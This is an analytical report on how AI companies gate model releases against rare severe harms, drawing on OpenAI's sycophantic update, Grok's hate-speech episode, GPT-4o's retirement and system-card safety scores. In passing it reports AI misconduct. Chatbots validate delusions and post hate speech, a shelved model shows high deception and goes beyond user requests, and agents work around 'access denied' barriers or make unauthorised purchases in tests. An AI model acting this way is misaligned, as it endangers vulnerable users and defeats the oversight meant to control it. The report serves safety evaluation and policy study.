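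The unease about HH also seems to have been more specific than OpenAI suggested. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion took place outside the formal checks, in which case the launch process did not record everything the company knew.

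A test for sycophancy would not have been hard to get. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted, and OpenAI was working on its own. Soon after the rollback, a developer named Tim Duffy had created a public one, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*.

The investigation's most important finding is that OpenAI rolled back to one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI described the responses of this version, GG from late March, as more balanced. It kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, To Vima's reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, also states that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

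Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. HH was live for only four days, so it cannot account for most of these crises. Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in April, had begun to discuss suicide with ChatGPT in March, and other users' crises developed over weeks or months. Reporters cannot establish from such cases how many crises would have happened anyway, or how many others they missed. Still, the cases suggest that the milder sycophancy OpenAI kept may have done more harm than the extreme version it withdrew.

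### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's main promise was to treat behavioural problems, including problems with personality, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on proxy measures or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped HH.

It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
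- give spot checks more weight in the final decision;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release;
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI's earlier post had promised more user control over ChatGPT's personality and new ways to gather public views on its default behaviour. OpenAI explained that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year before, and that this use would become a bigger part of its safety work.

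OpenAI's promise to block launches lacks a threshold. The company did not say how many testers must object, how serious their objection must be, who can overrule them or what evidence would settle the matter. Executives could consider a qualitative warning in good faith and still release the model. Georgetown Law found that by July 2025 OpenAI had described its fixes only in outline, so outsiders could not check whether it had made them.

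OpenAI also did not promise to contact people who had received the worst answers. Georgetown Law asked how the company had informed them. A rollback changes only the model's later answers, so a user who stopped taking medication before it may still be off the medication afterward.

### What a numerical limit would have changed

If OpenAI had already adopted the hypothetical limit of one severe harm per 20 million users per year, it could have tolerated 25 such harms a year among its 500 million weekly users. But it had almost no data on actual harms to compare with that limit.

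OpenAI knew N, the number of users, but not e, the share of users who reach a dangerous situation, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Its suicide and health tests gave some information about f, the chance of a bad response, but only for the situations they covered. Nobody knew c, the chance that a bad response causes severe harm. Without e and c, OpenAI would have had no estimate of harm to compare with a precise limit.

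A rule that blocks a release when an estimate is missing could have stopped HH. Under such a rule, a numerical limit would have helped mainly by forcing OpenAI to estimate f, at least roughly, before launching. OpenAI could have asked clinicians to write several hundred conversations in which a user shows signs of mania, delusion or suicidal intent, run HH and GG on all of them, and counted the bad responses. Users noticed the problem within a weekend, so this test would probably have revealed it too.

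A weaker rule, requiring only that an update be no worse than the version it replaces, would also have blocked HH if HH scored worse than GG. But it would have left GG in place indefinitely, because GG would have been the standard.

A limit that OpenAI checked only after release would have done little against HH. The update in the earlier example, at 30 severe harms a year, would cause about 10 in four months but only about a third of one in four days, which no quarterly count would detect. A count of harms is therefore most useful against a moderate, persistent fault, which GG seems to have been.

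HH flattered almost everybody, so people noticed at once and made fun of it, while GG's faults were less obvious and the model stayed available. People in serious danger may also be the least likely to complain, since somebody who believes he has made a great discovery has no reason to object when ChatGPT agrees.

### Other reversals

No company is known to have acted on a measured rate of severe harm in any of the other well-documented cases.

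| Change | Trigger | Harm attributed to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic roleplay, February 2023 | Concerns raised by Italy's data protection authority | Grief and a sense of rejection |
| xAI withdraws old instructions that an update had restored to Grok, July 2025 | Offensive public posts by the chatbot | None known |
| OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, August 2025 | The launch of the new model | Grief, disrupted work |
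| OpenAI restores GPT-4o for paying users, August 2025 | Protest by customers | Continued exposure to a riskier model |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Low use, and reportedly the difficulty of containing harm | Grief, and warnings of suicide |
| OpenAI makes ChatGPT use people's names again, December 2026 | Complaints | None known |

The last of these matters little for safety, but it shows how the usual process works. OpenAI had instructed an earlier model to use names less often, and some users then found that ChatGPT no longer addressed them by name unless they asked. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the company admitted it had overcorrected and began to release a fix. As with HH, many people could see the fault for themselves.

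### Grok's sixteen hours

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code behind Grok, its chatbot that answers posts publicly on the social network X, and accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Grok began to post hate speech and called itself "MechaHitler". The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI apologised, removed the old code and said it would publish the new system prompt.

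xAI then looked for the instructions responsible by running experiments that included removing parts of the prompt and observing the effect. In its statement, which Willison (2025) quoted, it blamed lines that told Grok not to fear offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. These led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already shown, including hatred. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that the bot had been too compliant.

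Grok had therefore developed a fault similar to GPT-4o's, but because xAI had in effect instructed it to agree, not because agreement had been rewarded in training, as at OpenAI. Changing a model's instructions requires no training, so a company that tests only newly trained models would miss faults introduced this way.

Public outrage was an effective warning in this case because anybody could read Grok's replies. Conversations with ChatGPT are private, so if a chatbot encourages a user's delusion in one, the public usually learns of it only if the user or a relative comes forward.

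### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) noted that there was no transition period and that old conversations opened in the new model. On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and it was available to all of them by 12 August. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

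GPT-5 seems to have been the safer model. It was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The week before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had conceded that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Within days of the launch, OpenAI restored GPT-4o because customers wanted it.

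Those customers had more than one reason to protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts tagged #keep4o from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they indicate what the protesters felt but not how many users felt the same way.

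The lack of choice also seems to have mattered. Posts that mentioned it were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say (28% versus 15%). Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% did so, although Lai considers this result only suggestive because the group is so small.

OpenAI apparently had not expected any of this. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that the industry had mostly judged new models by their benchmark scores rather than as replacements for companions or important tools.

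In September, OpenAI tried a measure between removing GPT-4o and giving users full access to it. ChatGPT could switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional subject, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. In the formula, this lowers f in dangerous situations and leaves the model unchanged the rest of the time. But the switch happened in the conversations that attached users valued most, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that such changes became part of the controversy.

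Commercial pressure also worked against the safer model. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and the goals accompanying the announcement included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and OpenAI let users choose a friendlier personality. By then OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it had a target only for user growth.

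### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had liked, but did not mention harm. But people briefed on the decision told the *Wall Street Journal* that officials had said in internal meetings that they were retiring GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain. The company also faced lawsuits over the model.

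These explanations could both be true, but they would lead to different rules. If OpenAI removed GPT-4o because few people used it, a popular model with the same rate of harm would have stayed. If OpenAI removed it because of the harm, it must have judged the harm too great, but it has not said how much was too much. Altman had said in October that GPT-4o was harming some users, and had promised to keep it for paying adults, at least for the time being.

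Even the size of the remaining group is unclear. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put 0.1% at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, while the *Journal* said it could be hundreds of thousands. The effect of a limit on harm depends heavily on which group of users is counted. If 500,000 people were still using GPT-4o, a limit of one severe harm per 20 million users per year would allow one such harm among them every 40 years. If OpenAI counted all of ChatGPT's users together, a few harms a year among GPT-4o's users would hardly affect the overall rate.

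The people who stayed were also probably not typical. They had to pay at least $20 a month and select GPT-4o from a menu for each new chat, so many were probably strongly attached to it. N was small, but e may have been far above average. A separate limit for each model would have taken this into account.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the models remained available through the company's API, and some users began using it to build their own substitutes. These substitutes may lack the protections that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT.

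### The harm of taking a model away

Withdrawing a model can itself hurt people. In the largest comparison, a team led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two changes (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). The changes were the launch of GPT-5 and the companion app Replika's removal of erotic roleplay after the Italian authority raised concerns about children.

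The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also used mental health words such as "depressed" or "suicide". De Freitas cautioned that such words are not diagnoses and that people who post on Reddit are not typical users. The figures also can't be converted into a rate of harm per user, because they are shares of posts.

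*The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who reported crying all morning. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and that thousands of others were saying they were alive because of it. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who has an AI companion, feared that removing GPT-4o could lead to suicides. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that healthy people may cope well but that others could grieve as they would for a friend.

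On the other side, the Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. Neither collection can show whether the model saved more people than it harmed, because online accounts from people it helped leave out those who died, and a support group hears mainly from people who have suffered. There is good evidence that withdrawing the model causes distress, but so far only warnings that it causes deaths or serious injuries.

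A sensible limit would count the harm caused by withdrawing a model as well as the harm caused by keeping it. The harm from withdrawal falls mostly in the weeks after the change, while a model that stays available can keep harming people for as long as they use it. If withdrawing a model prevents five severe harms a year but causes two, there are three fewer severe harms in the first year and five fewer in each later year.

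Delaying a model's withdrawal probably makes it worse. HH lasted four days, which gave people little time to become attached to it. Wu calculated that GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT for 641 days when OpenAI retired it, and had been the default for 451 of them. The six months between its return and its retirement gave users time to prepare but also let their attachments deepen.

Lai suggests softening such endings with archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Archives and early notice add little risk. Continued access is harder to justify on safety grounds because it keeps the model available to the people most attached to it, some of whom it may be harming.

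## How companies approve models and behaviour updates now

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing new models on conversations about suicide and emotional distress and publishing results. Neither is known to have published a score that a model must reach on these tests. The companies mostly compare a new model with earlier ones, and both have released models that did worse than their predecessors on tests involving suicide or self-harm.

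### The tests OpenAI added

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania, to the standard safety tests for its future models. Emotional reliance means that a user becomes attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI already tested for suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains how the company developed the tests. Staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, and outside clinicians reviewed the guides. OpenAI then assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. Another language model grades the responses, and the score is the share that comply with OpenAI's policies.

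OpenAI ran these tests on two versions of GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Between the August and October versions, the score rose from 27% to 92% on mental health, from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance, and from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI deliberately chose conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so the 27% does not mean that ChatGPT failed three-quarters of users in a crisis. But OpenAI had released the August version without a standard test that could have revealed the weakness, and that version was the default for seven weeks before the October version replaced it.

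The scores also depend on what counts as a good response. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. An automated grader can apply one interpretation consistently, but another reasonable interpretation might noticeably change a score of 92%.

OpenAI has continued to run the tests. In December 2025, it reported that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. It has since added several others:

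- **Simulated conversations:** An artificial user talks to the model at length and adapts to its answers. The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy, whereas the standard tests grade only the last one.
- **Tests for users under 18:** These cover self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.
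- **MentalHealthBench:** More than 80 mental health professionals helped to develop this test, which OpenAI made public in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, while this one also covers ordinary stress and difficult relationships.

### An update that did worse on self-harm

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind most everyday ChatGPT conversations, with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, also includes scores for several earlier versions. The table shows the percentage of responses that complied with policy.

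| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations: self-harm | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |
| Simulated conversations: mental health | 99.6 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| Simulated conversations: emotional reliance | 96.5 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Difficult prompts: self-harm | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Under 18: self-harm | 95.8 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
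| Under 18: eating disorders | 63.7 | 65.7 | 63.5 | 80.8 |

In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9% between June and August. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant. It released the model anyway, because it had not seen more undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tried the model on real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

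This argument has some merit. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI ran its offline tests without the additional safeguards used in ChatGPT. Sol also made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, so delaying it would have left people with worse medical information. And it still did better on self-harm than the version OpenAI ran in May.

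But a trial with real users can easily miss a change in something rare. Suppose 100,000 people try a new model for a week and one in 1,000 of them discusses suicide with it. If the share of those 100 people who get a bad response rises from 1% to 3%, the expected number rises from one to three, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI did not say how many such conversations its trial included, so outsiders can't tell whether the result was reassuring or the trial was too small.

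The decision resembles the one in April 2025, although OpenAI had since promised to act on proxy measures even when trials looked good. This time, the trial at least measured bad responses rather than how much users liked the model, but its favourable results still outweighed a clear warning from a proxy measure.

OpenAI considered the other simulated conversations "largely comparable" with those of the June update, but the share of messages that broke the policy on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, and the share that broke the policy on mental health rose from 0.9% to 1.9%. OpenAI found neither change statistically significant. Either could be due to chance, but all three scores worsened together, which is some reason to suspect a real decline.

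OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra, the next flagship model, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation and in all six categories for users under 18. It also reports improvement in conversations where no single message reveals that the user is in danger. But if the comparison was with the August version of Sol, Astra could have beaten it on self-harm while still doing worse than the June update.

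### What counts as a good score

OpenAI writes in both cards that it tests models without additional safeguards to make sure that their underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar". It gives no number for that bar, and readers can't infer one from the published scores. For example, in tests for users under 18, Sol scored 98.7% on self-harm and 80.8% on eating disorders, and OpenAI described its performance across these categories as strong. A bar of 95% would have kept the model from being released to teenagers, but 80% would be a surprisingly low bar for those with eating disorders.

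The number would be hard to interpret anyway, because OpenAI builds the tests from cases that its models were getting wrong. A score of 80.8% on very hard cases might be better than 95% on easier ones. OpenAI warns that the results do not represent error rates in ordinary use. Nobody can use them as f, the chance of a bad response in the formula from the first section, without knowing how much harder the test cases are than ordinary ones.

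Common Sense Media, the non-profit that had found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026 after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's more favourable assessment, because OpenAI was mostly measuring whether its models had improved, and a product can improve a great deal and still be unacceptable by a stricter standard.

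### Anthropic's repairs outside the model

Anthropic also has standing tests for personal harm. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic tests the model on longer conversations and on single messages, which it sorts into three groups: those that clearly indicate risk, harmless requests such as questions about suicide prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as fiction. The harmless requests matter because a model that refused to discuss suicide at all would do well on the dangerous messages but be useless to many people who need help.

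Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2026) includes charts on sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions, which show how Claude models perform relative to one another, not how often each one behaves badly. A reader can see which model is the least sycophantic but cannot work out whether it encourages a delusion in one conversation in ten or one in 10,000.

The 2026 cards contain several such comparisons. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 performed "comparably" to Opus 4.8 in tests that included user well-being and child safety, though its answers were sometimes too long and detailed when the aim was to reduce harm. Claude Fable 5, released in June, was worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic wrote that it had largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chatbot site. The next version, Fable 5.1,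 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved its behaviour.

A new system prompt is quick to write and easy to reverse, so it is a sensible fix for a problem found shortly before a launch. But it does not change the model, so people using Claude through other companies' products, which can have their own instructions, may still get the worse behaviour. This hardly matters if most vulnerable users are on claude.ai, but if many use companion apps that run on the same model, it could matter more than the improvement on Anthropic's site.

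In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published the results of more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it unusual access so that it could compare their chatbot apps with the programming interfaces that outside testers normally use. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes still struggle with fiction and roleplay about suicide. This independent result makes it more likely that the rising scores in companies' own tests reflect real progress.

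### Whether small updates get the same tests

In August, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of its coding tool, Codex, kept the July version under the same name, so the name no longer identifies a single version. OpenAI said the update would make ChatGPT's tone and behaviour more consistent, so it was partly a behaviour update in the sense used here. It still went through the full set of tests on self-harm, mental health, emotional reliance and users under 18.

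OpenAI treated its next updates similarly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an update on 7 October, has sections on users under 18, simulated mental health conversations and MentalHealthBench. So does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. This is a clear improvement on April 2025, when OpenAI explained the sycophantic update only after withdrawing it.

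These everyday updates may affect vulnerable users more than the most powerful models do. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, but its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents those models as tools for professional work, available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. Someone who opens ChatGPT to talk about suicide is probably more likely to reach an everyday model.

How companies handle smaller changes is less clear. The August card includes scores for the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, so OpenAI tested them at some point, but not necessarily before release. Changes to a system prompt are another possible gap. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. This is useful for comparing models, but the tests could not detect a fault introduced by the prompt, like the one that made Grok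 post hate speech in July 2025. Anthropic also tests some models on claude.ai. To close the gap, a company would have to repeat such tests whenever it edited the prompt, including when the edit was meant to make the model safer.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has cancelled a finished model because of its behaviour. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model would also go beyond what users had asked it to do without checking with them.

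The decision concerned the model's conduct as an agent, which carries out tasks such as writing software or making purchases, and not its answers to people in distress. OpenAI has not said what score would have been good enough. But the results for GPT-6 Astra, which it had released less than four weeks earlier, give some idea of what the bar allowed:

- In one test, the model encountered a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
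- In simulated office work, with the instructions about asking permission that users get by default, 3.0% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts ended in an unintended outcome such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.0%.

OpenAI deliberately made the office tasks adversarial. The barrier test mostly covers low-stakes situations, and OpenAI ran it without additional controls that would plausibly stop many of the workarounds. Neither rate therefore measures how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. A model with these results still passed, so OpenAI did not require perfect conduct in tests. Jain's explanation is compatible with two possibilities: GPT-6.1 Astra may have exceeded some fixed maximum, or it may simply have done worse than GPT-6 Astra.

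OpenAI required Astra-based models to pass "blocking" alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use them internally. In the same card, OpenAI does not call its tests on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance "blocking". It may still treat a very bad result on these tests as a reason to stop a release, but the only clear decline it has reported on them, in August, did not stop the release.

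### Age prediction as a launch criterion

An error rate may have helped delay one launch that concerned harm to individuals. OpenAI reportedly postponed its plan to allow sexual content for adults in ChatGPT, in part because its age-prediction system was classifying too many minors as adults.

The system estimates a user's age from signals such as behaviour. A teenager mistaken for an adult loses the protections meant for minors, while an adult mistaken for a teenager gets a restricted version of ChatGPT and has to prove their age. OpenAI can reduce either error by making the other more common. If ChatGPT had 20 million teenage users and the system missed 10% of them, two million minors would be able to see content intended for adults. Treating doubtful cases as minors might reduce that number to 500,000 but wrongly restrict millions of adults.

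This error rate is a more practical launch criterion than a count of suicides, because OpenAI can measure it before launch by comparing its predictions with the ages of people who have verified them. The error rate measures how many minors would be exposed to the content, but not how many of them would suffer severe harm from it, which could be many or almost none. A company that used it as a limit would still have to decide how many exposed minors were too many.

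OpenAI is not known to have published a maximum error rate for age prediction. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had strengthened age prediction and that the system now keeps checking for new signals. Adults wrongly placed in the teenage version can confirm their age through an outside company, but there is no comparable remedy for teenagers mistaken for adults, and many of them would have little reason to want one.

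### "No worse than the last model"

A relative gate requires a new model to do at least as well as the one it replaces, while an absolute gate requires it to reach a fixed score. Most comparisons in the 2026 cards are relative. An advantage of relative gates is that a company can compare two models on the same test without knowing how often bad responses lead to deaths. If the new model is better and equally popular, releasing it should reduce harm even if nobody knows how much harm there is.

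Companies can't apply a relative gate strictly, though, because with enough tests some score will almost always fall by chance. A rule that no score may decline would have blocked every update in the table above. The May update did worse than its predecessor on mental health, the June update did worse on eating disorders among users under 18, and the August update did worse on self-harm. So companies have to ignore small declines, and a natural choice is those that are not statistically significant.

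The trouble is that significance tests do not prevent the "boiling frog" dynamic described in the first section. Suppose that a company tests each version on 1,000 conversations and compares it only with the version before:

| Version | Bad responses per 1,000 | Significantly worse than the version before? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | – |
| Update 1 | 18 | No |
| Update 2 | 28 | No |
| Update 3 | 40 | No |
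| Update 4 | 54 | No |

Every update passes at the usual 5% significance level, yet the last version gives more than five times as many bad responses as the original. With the other numbers from the first section (200 million users, 1% of them in a dangerous situation each year, and one severe harm per 1,000 bad responses), expected severe harms would rise from 20 to 108 a year. The company would see the difference immediately if it compared the last version directly with the original.

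Larger tests would help because they can detect smaller declines. The company could also release an update only if the data rule out a decline larger than a stated margin, rather than releasing it unless the data show that it is worse. The first update in the table would fail under any margin tighter than about two percentage points, because a test of 1,000 conversations is too small to rule out a decline of that size. This approach would be slower and more expensive, and the margin would still allow some decline to accumulate over many updates.

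An absolute gate prevents unlimited drift, but it can approve an update that is worse than the current model or block one that is better. If the pass mark on self-harm were 85%, OpenAI's August update would have passed easily, despite having three times as many bad messages as the model it replaced. A pass mark of 95% would have blocked that update, but also the May update, which was slightly better than the version before it. Blocking an improvement for being too small leaves users with the worse model, unless the company withdraws that one too.

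The two rules therefore work better together. A company could require every model to stay above a fixed minimum and compare it with the best earlier version rather than the latest. Under the second requirement, the June score of 96.7% would have remained the standard after August, and OpenAI would have had to explain why each later model fell short of it. The company would still need to allow for chance, because the best score in a series is often partly luck.

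Either rule needs a test that stays the same. OpenAI replaces tests when models begin to get nearly everything right. It also warns readers not to compare scores from different cards directly, because its policies, graders and test cases change. These are sensible reasons for new tests, but the changes make a gradual decline hard to see from outside. OpenAI could keep a fixed set of conversations, hidden from the people training its models, and test every new version on it alongside the newer tests.

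## Measuring severe harm that is rare

A fixed set of test conversations would show whether a new model responds better than an old one, but not how many people either one harms. To estimate that, a company needs all four terms of the formula in the first section. It knows N, the number of users, quite well. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million users a week. It can estimate e, the share of users who reach a dangerous situation, and f, the chance that the model then responds badly, though with larger errors than the published percentages suggest. Nobody has a good estimate of c, the chance that a bad response causes severe harm that would not otherwise have happened.

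### How many users are in danger

OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress when it released the sycophantic update in April 2025. By October, OpenAI had estimated how many users showed such signs in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
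| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The head counts in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* are based on a total of 800 million users. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs in the same week.

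The formula's e covers a year, while these estimates cover a week. Over a year, e would be 0.15% if the same 1.2 million people discussed suicidal plans every week, and 7.8%, or about 62 million people, if a different 1.2 million did so each week. The expected number of harms would be 52 times as high in the second case. OpenAI could narrow this range without new science by counting distinct accounts over a year, but it is not known to have published such a count.

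High prevalence also doesn't mean that ChatGPT is harming people on that scale. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with this many users will have some in crisis. A person who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan may have had the plan for weeks, and may get a reply that helps.

OpenAI found these users with a system that flags conversations, and it acknowledges that a system that catches most real cases will also raise false alarms. When the sign is rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose 0.07% of a million users, or 700 people, show the sign. A detector with 90% sensitivity finds 630 of them. If it also has 99.9% specificity, it wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or 999 people. Only 39% of the 1,629 people it flags show the sign.

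Counting flags would give a prevalence of 0.16%, more than twice the true figure. A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them, but a tiny mistake about specificity can make the corrected figure badly wrong. If the company believed that specificity was 99.9% when it was really 99.95%, it would estimate prevalence at 0.014%, a fifth of the true figure. To measure specificity to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to check the private conversations of about 100,000 ordinary users. OpenAI published neither error rate with its estimates, and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved.

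Detectors also miss people. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. No parent account received an alert. A dozen trials are far too few to measure a rare failure, but they are evidence that a safeguard meant to work most of the time does not. If ChatGPT sent an alert in even a quarter of such cases, there would be only about a 3% chance of seeing no alerts across 12 accounts.

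OpenAI disputed the test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, the company said that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. Common Sense Media replied that its testers had linked some of the accounts early enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts. More trials of the same kind would not settle this, because the two disagree about whether the test accounts resemble those of real families.

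On the same day, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. It gave their average use as less than 15 minutes a day, but an average does little to help find e, since the people in danger are probably far from average. A more informative figure is the share of teenagers who used ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break, which was below 2% but could still be a lot of teenagers.

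### How often the model responds badly

In OpenAI's tests of October 2025, the new version of GPT-5 responded badly in far fewer of the difficult conversations than the August version did. OpenAI also estimated how far bad responses had declined in real use, and asked clinicians to compare the new version with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 responses. The results are easier to compare as reductions in the rate of bad responses:

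| Subject | Bad responses in the automated test | Reduction in the test | Estimated reduction in real use | Reduction from GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

A "bad" response here is any response that does not fully comply with OpenAI's written guides, so the category presumably includes both clumsy answers and encouragement of suicide.

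The clinicians' ratings showed a smaller improvement than the automated grader's. This is a little surprising, because the clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, which was probably worse than the August version of GPT-5. One possible reason is that OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned what the grader rewards. Another is that the clinicians often disagreed with each other, which tends to make real differences between models look smaller.

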